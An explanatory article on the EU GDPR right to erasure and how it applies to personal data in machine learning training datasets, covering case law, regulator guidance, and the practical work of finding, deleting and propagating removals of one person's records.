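# The EU right to be forgotten and personal data in machine learning datasets

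## The right to erasure and the path of personal data through machine learning

The right to erasure, or right to be forgotten, lets a person require an organisation to delete personal data about them. It is set out in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. In an ordinary database, someone looks up the record and deletes it. Machine learning makes erasure harder because organisations copy the record into a training dataset, the examples from which a model learns. They also compute other data from it, sometimes including artificial records that resemble the real ones, and use it to set the numbers inside a model, where it is no longer stored in any one place.

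People often invoke the right to erasure, but the requests are spread unevenly across organisations. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators agree common guidance, published the results of an inquiry by 32 data protection regulators in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Of the 764 organisations that replied, most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Public bodies sent 431 of the replies, so the survey results describe them better than companies that train AI models. Even so, erasure is the most common subject in the EDPB's register of final decisions on cross-border cases, with more than 500 entries.

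### From search results to Article 17

The right took its present form after a dispute over two old newspaper pages. In March 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to the Spanish data protection authority that a Google search for his name led to pages of the daily *La Vanguardia* from January and March 1998. The pages carried notices of a property auction to recover his social security debts. The proceedings had ended years before, and he wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages and Google to stop linking to them. The authority upheld his complaint against Google but rejected the one against the newspaper, which had published the notices on the order of a ministry that wanted as many bidders as possible. Google challenged the decision in a Spanish court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

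The 1995 directive then in force already gave people a right to the erasure of data that an organisation processed in breach of its rules, and a right to object to processing. In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU applied both rights to search engines. It reasoned that a search on a name gives any internet user a structured overview of that person's life, which would otherwise be very hard to put together. The search company was therefore responsible for its own use of the data, separately from the newspaper. The court also held that the lawful use of accurate data can become unlawful over time, once the data are no longer relevant to the purpose. The auction notices were sixteen years old. The court said that the person's rights generally outweigh both the company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information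 under that name, though the balance may differ for someone with a role in public life. Costeja González did not have to show that the links harmed him.

Google had to remove the links only from the results for his name, and the newspaper could leave its pages online.

Lawmakers then wrote the right into the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which replaced the directive. Article 17 lists six grounds for erasure, more than the directive had offered, and five sets of exceptions. If an organisation has made the data public and must erase them, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased too.

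Article 17 covers delisting as well as deletion. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) explain that delisting leaves the data on the source website and in the search engine's own index and cache. Other search terms can still bring up the page. The search company must erase the data fully only in exceptional cases, for instance if it has ignored a website's instructions to crawlers, the programs that copy pages for indexing. The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026) gives the example of an adult who regrets an embarrassing forum post written at age 14. The search engine should normally delist the post, but it stays on the forum.

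### The basic legal terms

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and that person is the data subject. A patient number is personal data, even without a name, if someone can use it, alone or with other information, to work out who the patient is. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it must answer an erasure request.

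The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which is information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. A controller that has truly anonymised a record therefore has no personal data left to erase. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Removing names is often not enough to make data anonymous. The EDPB inquiry found that many controllers anonymise records instead of deleting them, and that some had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes.

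Replacing names with codes while someone keeps the key is called pseudonymisation. Whether the coded data counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice ruled on this in September 2025, in a case that arose from the winding-up of a Spanish bank (CJEU, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025). Under the ruling, it matters whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people behind the codes (Inside Privacy, *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*). The same table can therefore be personal data for the hospital that keeps the key and perhaps anonymous for a university that has no way to obtain it. The definition of personal data was under negotiation in late 2026, as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. In October the member states agreed to defend the existing wording in the coming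 talks (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### Maria, and what training does

Maria, an invented example, was once a hospital patient, and her record is one row in a table of 10,000. The hospital fits a model to this table and uses the model to produce a synthetic table, which contains artificial records. Someone also mentioned Maria by name in a post on a public forum. The post is part of a web crawl, which is a mass copy of web pages, and a company has trained a language model on the crawl.

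A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. The numbers are its parameters, or weights, and training means setting them from examples. Suppose the hospital wants to predict the length of a patient's stay from the patient's age:

days = a + b × age

Here a and b are the parameters. The training program starts from arbitrary values, say a = 1 and b = 0.1, and reads Maria's row. She is 40 and stayed nine days, but the formula gives five. The program then changes each parameter slightly, in the direction that reduces the error. In the usual method, gradient descent, the rule is:

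new value = old value − η × slope

The slope measures how fast the error grows as that parameter increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If η = 0.00001 and the error is half the squared difference, a becomes 1.00004 and b becomes 0.1016. The formula now predicts 5.06 days for Maria, which is slightly closer to the true value.

The program goes on to the next patient and changes the parameters again, starting from the values they had after Maria's row. After 10,000 rows, there are still only two parameters. Her row has affected both, and nobody can tell from the parameters alone which part of their values came from her.

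A language model learns in the same way on a far larger scale. It has billions of parameters and is trained to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before. The post about Maria supplies a few dozen such predictions, and each one shifts the parameters slightly. Shrishak, in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a report submitted to the EDPB in March 2024, lists reasons why these shifts are hard to undo. Every update depends on all the earlier ones. Training draws and orders the examples at random, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Researchers also have only a limited understanding of how any one example affects the parameters of a large network.

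A model does not necessarily contain everything in its training data. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues point out in *Models in the dark* (2026) that a model may retain nothing recognisable of a given record, because it has too few parameters or because of chance in training. It may also produce statements about a person that were never in the data. But models can sometimes reproduce training examples word for word or nearly so, which is called memorisation. Finding Maria's post in the crawl therefore does not show whether the model has retained it.

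### The stages of the path

Collection comes first. Hospital staff export the 10,000 rows from the patient system, and the crawler saves a copy of the forum page. There are now two copies of Maria's record and two of the post. If the forum deletes its page the next day, the crawler's copy remains.

Next, engineers clean the data. At the hospital they remove names and fill in missing values, while the company discards duplicate pages and spam. Grasshoff and colleagues note that changing values at this stage can affect the right to erasure. One reason is that an altered row is harder to match to the person who asks for its deletion.

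Labelling adds information to each example. A doctor might mark Maria's row as a case of a certain disease, and a program might score the forum post for rudeness. Combining sources can also create new personal data, for instance when a developer links two records that nobody had connected.

Developers then train the model, usually holding back part of the data to test it, and deploy it. Some run it as a service on their own computers, while others distribute copies, which recipients may train further on their own data. Participants in such a chain typically know nothing about anyone more than one step away, so the company that trained on Maria's post may not know how many later models were built from its own. Users also type new personal data into deployed models, and some operators keep the inputs and outputs for further training.

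The hospital trains a generator on the 10,000 rows. The generator's parameters capture patterns such as how age, diagnosis and length of stay are related, and the hospital uses it to produce rows for patients who do not exist. Suppose the hospital gives this synthetic table to a software firm, which trains a model on it to predict readmissions. The firm's engineers have never seen Maria's record, but her row helped set the parameters of the generator that produced their training data. Her influence on their product may be too small to detect, or it may be considerable if her case was very unusual.

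### Four things that "erase my data" could mean

Maria now asks the hospital and the company to erase her data. The GDPR does not define erasure. The 2025 Leiden Law Blog post *Erasing personal data in an AI era* notes that past decisions have accepted destruction, anonymisation and delisting as forms of erasure, depending on the case. Scholars disagree about how well the right fits machine learning. Grasshoff and colleagues cite some who consider the law's technology-neutral wording a strength, and others who think remembering and forgetting are human notions that do not apply to machines. Separating the different things Maria might want removes much of the difficulty.

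She might want the source records deleted, which are her row in the hospital's patient system and the post on the forum's server. This is erasure in the everyday sense, and machine learning hasn't changed the task much.

She might also want the copies and the derived data deleted. Derived data is anything computed from a training dataset, such as the cleaned version of her row, the disease label or the rudeness score. Most of the work is in finding all this data. The forum, the maker of the crawl and the company may each be a controller for the copy it holds, so she may need to send more than one request.

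According to Shrishak, a controller must remove Maria's influence from the models as well as delete the training data, because deleting the data does not change parameters it has already helped to set. This is easy for the two-parameter formula above, since the hospital only has to remove Maria's row and run the program again. Doing the same for a large language model is extremely expensive.

Finally, she might only want the language model to stop producing statements about her. The company can do this with an output filter, which blocks certain content without changing the model's parameters. This resembles what Costeja González obtained, since Google kept the page in its index and only stopped showing it in searches for his name. But delisting leaves the page available through other searches because the public may have good reason to read it, whereas a company that filters its model's answers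 is mainly saving itself the cost of changing the model. Grasshoff and colleagues do not count such measures as erasure, because the data stays in the model.

A controller can do any one of these without doing the others. The company could retrain its model without the post, then collect the post again in its next crawl if the forum has kept it online. The hospital could delete Maria's row and keep using the generator. The legal outcome can also differ for each, because the exceptions in Article 17 apply only "to the extent that processing is necessary" for the purpose in question. If national law requires the hospital to keep patient files for a number of years, Maria cannot have her file deleted before that period ends. But that requirement does not by itself entitle the hospital to keep her row in the table it uses to make synthetic data.

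## When a person can require erasure of training data

An organisation must erase personal data on request only if at least one of the six grounds in Article 17(1) of the GDPR applies. Even then, Article 17(3) lets it refuse to the extent that it needs the data for certain purposes, such as research. Which ground applies depends largely on the organisation's legal basis, the reason in Article 6 that allowed it to use the data. A hospital may have its patients' consent, while a company that copies web pages usually has no consent and relies on its legitimate interest.

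### The grounds for erasure

A controller must erase data that it no longer needs for its purpose. Whether this covers training data depends largely on how the developer described that purpose. A company that collected text to train one particular model arguably has no use for the text once the model is finished. If it gave its purpose as developing language models in general, it will say it needs the text for the next version. Researchers have more freedom to keep data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, a draft from April 2026, accept that researchers may need to keep data after a project ends, for instance so that others can reproduce the results.

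Someone who gave consent can withdraw it at any time, and the controller must then erase the data unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. Under Article 7(3), withdrawal does not affect the lawfulness of what the controller did with the data beforehand. For example, a volunteer who leaves a study can normally have her scans removed from the training dataset, but her withdrawal does not make training already done on them unlawful.

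People whose data a company has scraped from the web have no consent to withdraw, but they have a right to object. The EDPB (2024) confirmed in an opinion on AI models that this right, in Article 21, applies whenever a developer relies on legitimate interest. The person must give reasons relating to their particular situation. France's supervisory authority, the CNIL, gives the examples of compromising photographs in a dataset and statements that someone made online as a minor in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024). If the reasons lack detail, the controller can ask for more, but according to the EDPB's draft guidelines it cannot dismiss an objection just because the person did not elaborate.

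The company must then stop using the data unless it can show "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. This test is harder than the one it had to pass before it started, when it weighed its interest against those of people in general. Now it has to justify using this person's data despite the reasons they have given. If it grants the objection, it should as a rule also grant a request for erasure. While it is deciding, the person can demand under Article 18 that it store the data but not otherwise use it, with a few exceptions. A company about to begin a training run would have to leave the disputed text out.

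The person can also argue that the company never had a valid legal basis. Article 17 requires a controller to erase data it has processed unlawfully, and the person needs no special reasons for the request. Processing can be unlawful because the company's interest does not outweigh those of the people concerned. It can also be unlawful under Article 9, which prohibits the use of data that reveal a person's health, religion, political opinions or several other sensitive matters, unless an exception applies. Privacy International's *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* argues that developers have trained their models on personal data without an adequate legal basis. If that is right, everyone whose data are in a scraped dataset can require erasure.

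The two remaining grounds apply when a law requires erasure, or when an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent. They matter less for scraped text.

### The Cologne decision on Meta's training data

In May 2025 a German court had to decide whether legitimate interest could support AI training on a very large scale. Meta had announced on 14 April that from 27 May it would train its AI on what adult users had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, including photos, comments and reviews. It had postponed a similar plan in 2024 after the Irish supervisory authority (DPC) and others raised concerns. This time Meta let users object and removed some identifying details from the data, and the DPC did not stop it.

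The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the association considered the matter urgent because data is difficult to remove from an AI once it has gone in. The court rejected the application on 23 May, after the summary examination usual in urgent cases. The association has published the judgment.

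The court followed the three steps of the legitimate interest test. Meta wanted to build an assistant adapted to regional habits, and the court accepted this as a legitimate interest because commercial aims qualify. It then asked whether Meta needed the posts. The association had suggested using anonymised or synthetic data, or only users' conversations with Meta's AI, but the court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. It added that it could not impose requirements that were impossible to meet, because the EDPB had accepted that legitimate interest can in principle support AI training.

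The balance of interests was a closer question. In Meta's favour, the posts were already public and search engines could find them. But the court held that users could reasonably expect their use in training only for posts from 26 June 2024 onwards, when Meta had first planned to start. For older posts, the court relied on Meta having given users about six weeks to object or make their posts private.

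People who appear in someone else's posts could not opt out this way, because only the account holder could object. Nobody could object to the use of data from the accounts of schools, companies and fan pages. The court acknowledged this but considered the danger of concrete harm small, partly because a detail that occurs only once will probably get lost in the mass of data.

The court conceded that the limited ability to delete data from a trained model clearly calls a central right into question. It was somewhat reassured by Meta's statement at the hearing that it would not use such data for training again, and concluded that the information would more or less fade. The association had not contested this in any detail. Even if the court was right about later models, copies of a model that Meta had already released would not change.

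The most contentious part of the judgment concerns sensitive data. The court had no doubt that the posts contained some. Article 9 makes an exception for data that people have made public themselves, such as posts about their own health, but this does not cover what they write about others. In 2023 the CJEU had ruled, in another case about Meta, that Article 9's prohibition covers a whole dataset if the data was collected in one piece, even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. The Cologne court nevertheless held that when a developer is not seeking sensitive data, the affected person must first "activate" the prohibition by asking for removal. It took this idea from a 2019 CJEU ruling on search engines. The court argued that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in the EU, which lawmakers who wanted Europe to lead in AI could not have intended.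 It left open whether the CJEU should decide the point in later proceedings.

The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the dismissal convincing and in line with the views of the DPC and the EDPB. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* predicted criticism of the court's treatment of sensitive data and minors, and noted that the ruling is preliminary and does not bind other courts.

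The comparison with search engines seems to be the weakest step in the argument. When a search company removes a link on request, the harm largely stops, but deleting a post from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. People would have to request erasure before training began, and someone mentioned in a stranger's post may never learn that there is anything to erase.

The decision also offers little support to companies that scrape the web. The court said scraping would intrude on people's rights much more, because Meta's protective measures would not apply. It did not accept that the AI industry's practice of scraping determines what people should expect.

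### When the controller can refuse

Article 17(3) allows a refusal to erase data when processing it is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A newspaper can rely on this to keep an article online, but it must weigh the person's interests in each case. In its 2025 inquiry, the EDPB found online newspapers and similar outlets that cited this freedom without documenting any such assessment. An AI developer can't simply rely on the publisher's justification. In *Google Spain*, the CJEU assessed the search company's use of the data separately from the newspaper's, and the same logic suggests that a developer must show why its own copy is necessary for expression or information. A developer might be able to show this for a minister's speeches, but that seems unlikely for a forum post about a private person.

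Other exceptions cover legal duties and public tasks, public health, and legal claims. Each protects only the use that requires the data, as with the hospital's duty to keep patient files. A developer that must preserve a dataset as evidence in a lawsuit cannot rely on that exception to train another model on it.

The research exception is more promising for developers. The GDPR understands scientific research broadly and includes privately funded work. The EDPB's draft guidelines set out six factors for recognising it:

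- a methodical and systematic approach
- adherence to the ethical standards of the field
- results that others can verify and criticise
- independent and qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new, or to apply existing knowledge in new ways

A project that meets all six criteria counts as research unless there is reason to conclude otherwise. If it does not meet all six, the controller has to explain why it should count. In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up studies bias in generative AI with a university. The project qualifies because an independent ethics board reviews it and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper, even though the start-up may use the results commercially. In another example, a retailer analyses its sales data to improve its marketing, which does not qualify.

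Training a chatbot for sale falls somewhere between the two. The developer's engineers may be qualified and work methodically, but they are probably not free to choose their questions or publish what they find. Others can also verify little if the company keeps its data and methods secret, although the guidelines allow for trade secrets, so secrecy alone may not be decisive. A separate study within an AI company is much more likely to qualify as research than the product itself.

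The developer must then show that erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and the guidelines set a high threshold for this. If a project uses data from a large number of people, deleting one person's data may well do it no serious harm. A refusal is easier to justify if the project has few participants and each one matters to the outcome, or if researchers are still following a trend over a long period. In the guidelines' example, an institute studies the history of a piece of software, and a programmer who has changed his first name wants his old one removed from the record. The institute can refuse because its research has to show who contributed at each point in time.

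This works against anyone training on web-scale data. The Cologne court accepted that one person's post disappears in the mass of data, but a developer who relies on that argument can hardly also claim that its research would fail without the post.

The draft gives researchers more leeway when people object. Under Article 21(6), a controller can reject an objection if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest, and the EDPB would extend this to private bodies whose legitimate interest coincides with a public one. They would still have to consider the person's particular situation, and the number of people in the dataset also matters. The consultation on the draft ran until 25 June 2026 (Inside Privacy, *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research*, 2026), so the final wording may differ.

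### Identifying the person, and the time limit

A request can also fail because the controller cannot tell which data belong to the person. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that does not need to identify the people in its data does not have to keep or collect extra information just to answer requests. It may decline to erase if it can show, as Article 12 requires, that it cannot identify the person, and it must tell the person so where possible. The person can reopen the request by supplying information that makes identification possible.

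Checking who sent a request is separate from finding that person's data. If a controller has reasonable doubts that a request in Maria's name came from her, it can ask the sender for proof of identity, even when it knows exactly where Maria's data are.

The controller has one month to tell the person what it has done. It can take up to two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but must tell the person about the delay and the reasons for it within the first month. If it refuses, it must explain why within a month and say that the person can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court. Requests are free unless they are manifestly unfounded or excessive.

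Article 11 looks like a loophole. A developer could strip the names from a dataset, leave enough detail for a neighbour to recognise someone, and then tell that person that it cannot find their data. The data would still be personal and covered by the GDPR, but the person could not use the right to erasure, and the developer would benefit from a problem it had created. Privacy International argues more generally that nobody should be allowed to use new technologies whose design makes it impossible to uphold people's rights.

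Requiring developers to keep identifying data so that they can act on erasure requests could be worse for privacy. Suppose a developer blurs the faces in a million street photographs. To find one person on request, it would have to keep an unblurred set and run face recognition on everyone in it. The CNIL says that developers need not keep faces or other identifiers just to handle such requests, and that the exercise of rights cannot justify overly intrusive methods.

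This reply is persuasive for photographs but less so for scraped text, because a developer can keep the address of each source page without learning anything new about anyone. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, expects developers who scrape to keep these addresses so that they can tell people where their data came from. It also recommends telling people which details would help the developer find them in the data, such as a username or a copy of a picture. A developer that discarded the addresses and then gave this reply would have a weak case before the CNIL.

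### What the 2025 inquiry found

The 32 authorities in the EDPB's inquiry contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 replies. Nine authorities conducted formal investigations and the others gathered facts. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average, according to the results the EDPB adopted in February 2026. More than a dozen reported problems with the exceptions, which some controllers applied without looking at the individual case.

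Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for them and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. Backups protect data against ransomware and other attacks, which is a good reason not to tamper with them. The EDPB accepts that deleting single records from them may be unwise, but then the controller should keep track of erasure requests and reapply them whenever it restores a backup. This is essential for training data, because if engineers restore last year's dataset without reapplying those requests, all the records deleted since then come back and are used to train the next model.

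Controllers that anonymise records instead of deleting them can keep using the data for statistics, and some may find this easier than deletion. Developers have another reason to anonymise, since a row without a name is usually just as useful for training. The partial masking and codes that some controllers used do not meet the GDPR's requirements. Some medium-sized organisations used strong methods and some large ones used weak masking, so size was a poor guide to quality.

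### Maria's two requests

Maria's claim against the hospital depends on its legal basis for putting her row in the training table. If she consented, she can withdraw her consent, and the hospital must delete the row unless it has another legal basis. If it relies on a public task, as a public hospital might, she has to object and give her reasons. The hospital may answer that the table serves scientific research, but losing one patient's row out of 10,000 will rarely do serious harm to that research.

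A rare disease would complicate this. The EDPB says it can support an objection, because other people might recognise the patient even without a name. But the hospital's argument for keeping her row is strongest if it is studying that disease and has only a handful of cases. It would still have to show that it strictly needs her data, and take into account the risk that someone will recognise her.

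A hospital that removed the names from its training data may answer a patient's erasure request by saying that it cannot find her record. This is untrue if it kept a key linking the records to names. If it did not, the patient can supply her age, diagnosis and length of stay, which may be enough to single out her record.

Maria has two possible arguments against the company that trained on the forum post. If the post mentions her illness, she can say that the company is processing health data unlawfully, since someone else published it. Even under the Cologne court's reading, her request would activate the prohibition on processing such data. If the post contains nothing sensitive, she can dispute the company's legitimate interest, but objecting to the processing is more direct. She might explain that the post reveals where she lives and that a former partner is looking for her. The company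 would then need a compelling reason to keep the post, which would be hard to show for one post among billions. Including the forum page's address in her request would make it harder for the company to claim that it doesn't know which Maria she is.

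## Finding and deleting one person's records in a dataset and its copies

Suppose the hospital and the company both accept Maria's requests. The hospital has 10,000 rows and a key that links them to names, so its engineers can find hers in a minute. The company has billions of pages. Its engineers have to find the post and any copies of it, decide what to do about things other people wrote about her, delete what they find, and recompute anything derived from it. Both organisations then have to deal with everyone who already holds a copy of their dataset.

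### Matching the person

Most people will give their name, which is often a poor search term. If 3,000 people share Maria's name, the search returns pages about all of them, and the company must ask her which are about her or risk deleting someone else's data. The search also misses pages that contain only a username or a misspelling of her name.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) shows how much manual work a reliable match can take. The researchers audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from web pages saved between 2014 and 2022. In a random sample of 12.8 million, a program for detecting personal details flagged names in 1.3 million captions, but many of its detections were wrong and the researchers had to check by hand. When they searched the sample for résumés, they got 3,770 hits and could still download 3,634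 of the images. Only 805 showed a legible résumé that was not an obvious fake. They matched 168 of these to real people online, requiring at least three shared details such as job title and city. From this they estimate that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés that can be matched in this way.

Coded records need the same kind of matching. If the hospital has destroyed the key, its engineers have to rely on the details Maria gives them. Perhaps 100 patients in the table are 40 years old, five of them stayed nine days, and one of those five had her diagnosis. But if someone rounded the ages to the nearest ten during cleaning, the same search might return six rows, and deleting them all would also delete five other patients' records.

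A face search needs no name, but it produces too many false matches at this scale. A face detector found at least one face in about a quarter of 100,000 random CommonPool images, which suggests that about 3.2 billion images in the whole dataset contain faces. If a matching program confused two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search with Maria's photograph would return about 3,200 pictures of other people. The CNIL also rules out intrusive methods of this kind.

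The address of the web page is usually the best search term because it is exact, but it fails when the dataset's copy came from a different address. Of the 168 résumés, 107 were on image servers belonging to Bing and Pinterest. The people named in them would probably have given the address of their own website or LinkedIn profile, and a search for that address would have found nothing.

### Copies, quotations and other people's posts

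Once the engineers have found one copy, they can look for others. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code computed from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, but if a website shrinks or recompresses a picture, its hash changes completely. A perceptual hash changes only slightly after small edits to a picture, so searching with perceptual hashes finds more copies, but also more pictures that merely look alike.

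For text, a common method is to cut each document into overlapping runs of words and compare the two sets of runs, A and B:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The top of the fraction counts the runs that both texts contain, and the bottom counts those in either. Suppose Maria's post has 30 words, which makes 28 three-word runs, and someone writes a 100-word reply that quotes ten consecutive words from it. The reply has 98 runs and shares eight with the post, so the similarity is 8 / 118, or about 0.07. A near-duplicate detector might use a threshold of 0.8 and would miss the quotation, even if it includes her address. Dividing by the 28 runs in her post instead gives 0.29. This measure finds more quotations, but also more texts that share a stock phrase by chance.

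Copies on other websites matter because the person may believe the original was the only one. Hong and colleagues traced a document showing a US social security number to a social media account in the holder's name. The same image was on a second site, which CommonPool included, so deleting the post would not have been enough. Twenty of the 168 résumés had duplicates across image-hosting sites.

Copy detectors can't find what other people wrote or photographed independently. A neighbour's post about "the woman at number 12" shares no words with Maria's own, and only someone who knows the street could connect it to her. Some records also concern several people. The auditors found résumés that gave the contact details of referees, the name of the applicant's father and the birth dates of children. If a referee asks for erasure, the developer can black out two lines or drop the whole résumé.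 Dropping it is easier, and the developer loses little by removing one image among billions. A hospital would have to be more careful with a clinical note about a mother and her baby, since the baby's record may be incomplete without it.

### Deleting the rows and recomputing the rest

CommonPool's makers released a table of links, captions and other details, with a program that downloads the pictures, rather than the images themselves. Once a website removes a picture, later downloads of the dataset will not include it, even if the person never contacts the dataset's makers. All the links in the audited sample worked in March 2023, but 21.4% no longer worked by April 2025. However, the caption, which may contain the person's name, stays in the table with the dead link, and anyone who downloaded the picture earlier still has it.

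After a company deletes a row from the table, the picture is still online, and the next crawl may collect it again. To prevent this, the company needs to keep a list of what it has deleted and check it before each new collection. The list can hold a hash of the picture's web address instead of the address, although anyone who knows the address can compute the hash and see that it is on the list. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) suggest that developers also let people join an opt-out list before any data is collected.

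Then comes the derived data. Some of it is easy to correct. If the hospital has stored the average length of stay, it can take Maria out without looking at the other rows:

new average = (n × old average − her value) / (n − 1)

If 10,000 patients stayed an average of 5 days and she stayed nine, the average without her is 49,991 / 9,999, or 4.9996 days. The engineers cannot correct a median this way, so they need the rows again to recalculate it. If they used the original average to fill gaps in other patients' records, her stay also slightly affected those records.

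Other derived data is easier to overlook. CommonPool's download program copies the details that cameras store inside image files into separate fields. The auditors re-examined 5,000 images with location tags and found precise coordinates in 28.6% of them. Deleting only the picture leaves any coordinates behind. Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent pictures or text so that programs can find similar ones, can also remain. Some search indexes mark an embedding as deleted but keep its numbers until someone rebuilds the index.

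Removing duplicates can also undo a deletion. Suppose five websites carried Maria's post, the company's cleaning program kept one copy, and engineers deleted that copy from the cleaned dataset. When they run the same program on the raw crawl a year later, it keeps one of the other four copies, even if the deleted one is missing from the crawl. To avoid this, they have to delete every copy from the raw data too and record which pages the program treated as duplicates. How much of Maria's data remains in other things made from the dataset, such as a filter or a synthetic table, has to be measured separately.

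### How much a developer must keep for the search

Finding and deleting a person's records is easier if the developer has recorded where each item came from. But the CNIL has dropped its 2024 requirement that developers who scrape keep the address of every page. According to the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), published in January, the GDPR does not go into that level of detail. One way to make a very large text dataset searchable is to keep the addresses and index the data by them. The developer can then ask people for the address of the page that concerns them. Developers still do not have to keep identifying details just to answer later requests, and those that cannot identify people do not have to keep the training data for that purpose either.

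A developer that discarded the web addresses it scraped therefore has a better defence in France than it had two years ago, but it still needs enough documentation of its sources to show that it complied with the GDPR. The EDPB's draft calls a searchable list of scraped addresses, with the date of collection, good practice where possible. Neither authority makes the list compulsory, which seems a mistake for scraped text. The addresses cost little to store, and without them a developer may be unable to carry out most erasure requests, even if it has promised to honour them.

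Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that it does not link personal data in its training data to specific individuals, and that this limits its ability to find one person's information on request. This is consistent with Article 11, but it leaves people to find their own information in the data.

A public search tool would help people find their own records in a dataset. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes image datasets, once had a tool for searching its images by text, but Hong and colleagues warn that people could also use it to gather information about someone else. A list of web addresses carries less of this risk because it does not show what the pages contain.

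Sensitive data has stricter rules. The EDPB's draft accepts the search-engine comparison that the Cologne court used, but only for sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally, despite filters and other precautions. The developer must delete this data as soon as it is identified. A request that plausibly indicates sensitive content is enough to require deletion, so Maria would not have to prove that the post describes her illness.

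### What LAION removed

LAION's best-known dataset, LAION-5B, was a table of 5.8 billion image links and captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained 1,008 links to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) acknowledged that Article 17 required the immediate deletion of such data.

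The revision took eight months. LAION (2024) reports that two child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes of known material, and Thiel supplied others. LAION compared them with hashes of its own images and removed 2,236 matching links without anyone opening them. This was possible only because LAION had already computed its own hashes in early 2023 to stop attackers from slipping false images into the dataset.

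Ordinary photographs of children were harder to find, because nobody had a list of them. Human Rights Watch (2024) reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset and found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, some with details that made them easy to trace. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links. LAION could confirm private information in only some of them but removed every match, and Human Rights Watch verified that the photos it had reported were gone. Both removals went well once LAION had the exact links or hashes, but LAION could not find the photos of the remaining children.

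An individual with only a name or a face had a harder time. In 2022 an artist who posts as Lapine discovered that the dataset included a photograph of her face that a doctor had taken for her medical file. According to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*, she had little chance of getting the link deleted, because LAION processed requests only if the image came with identifying data such as a name or telephone number. LAION's *Questions, answered* offers EU citizens a takedown form and accepts requests about pictures that show them, but says that a name in a caption is not personal data if the picture does not show the person. Both rules look too narrow, because people can recognise a face without a name, and a caption that names a patient relates to that patient even if the picture shows only a clinic.

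### Common Crawl's fixed archives

LAION-5B and CommonPool came from Common Crawl, a US non-profit that has published copies of web pages since 2007. In *Setting the Record Straight*, its director, Skrenta (2025), explains that the copies are stored in files that Common Crawl cannot edit after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the page out of later crawls and hides it from its public search tools, but does not change the old files.

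Skrenta was replying to an article in *The Atlantic* that had accused Common Crawl of misleading publishers. Tobitt (2026) recounts in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that the magazine found material from the *New York Times* and Danish publishers still available after Common Crawl had agreed to remove it. Skrenta denied lying and said nobody had claimed that the removals were instantaneous or complete. He added that a search result of "no captures" does not show what the archive contains. People who get that result for their own page therefore can't conclude that it has been deleted. In June 2026 a trade body for US publishers demanded that Common Crawl delete its members' content from the existing files as well.

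These were copyright disputes, but a person requesting erasure under Article 17 would face the same fixed files. Fixed archives let researchers know that two people who cite the same file have read the same thing. The EDPB tolerates old records in backups, but people restore backups only in an emergency, whereas developers download Common Crawl's files to use them. Common Crawl could issue a corrected file under a new name, which would preserve the record of what changed. This would be expensive in an archive of many petabytes, and probably feasible only if Common Crawl collected requests and processed them together.

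It is also uncertain whether the GDPR applies to Common Crawl, a US organisation. Hong and colleagues think that its crawling could count as monitoring people in the EU, which would bring it under the GDPR. European regulators took a similar view of Clearview AI, a US company that built a face-search service from scraped photographs.

### Telling those who have copies

The GDPR has two rules for data that has already left the controller. Under Article 19, the controller must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell the person who the recipients are if the person asks. If the hospital gave its table to two universities, it has to write to both, and Maria can also contact them herself.

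When a controller has made data public, Article 17(2) requires it only to take reasonable steps to inform others, because it may not know who has copies. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost, and they do not have to succeed. In both situations, the controller only has to pass on information, and the recipient may have its own legal basis or exception to consider before deleting anything.

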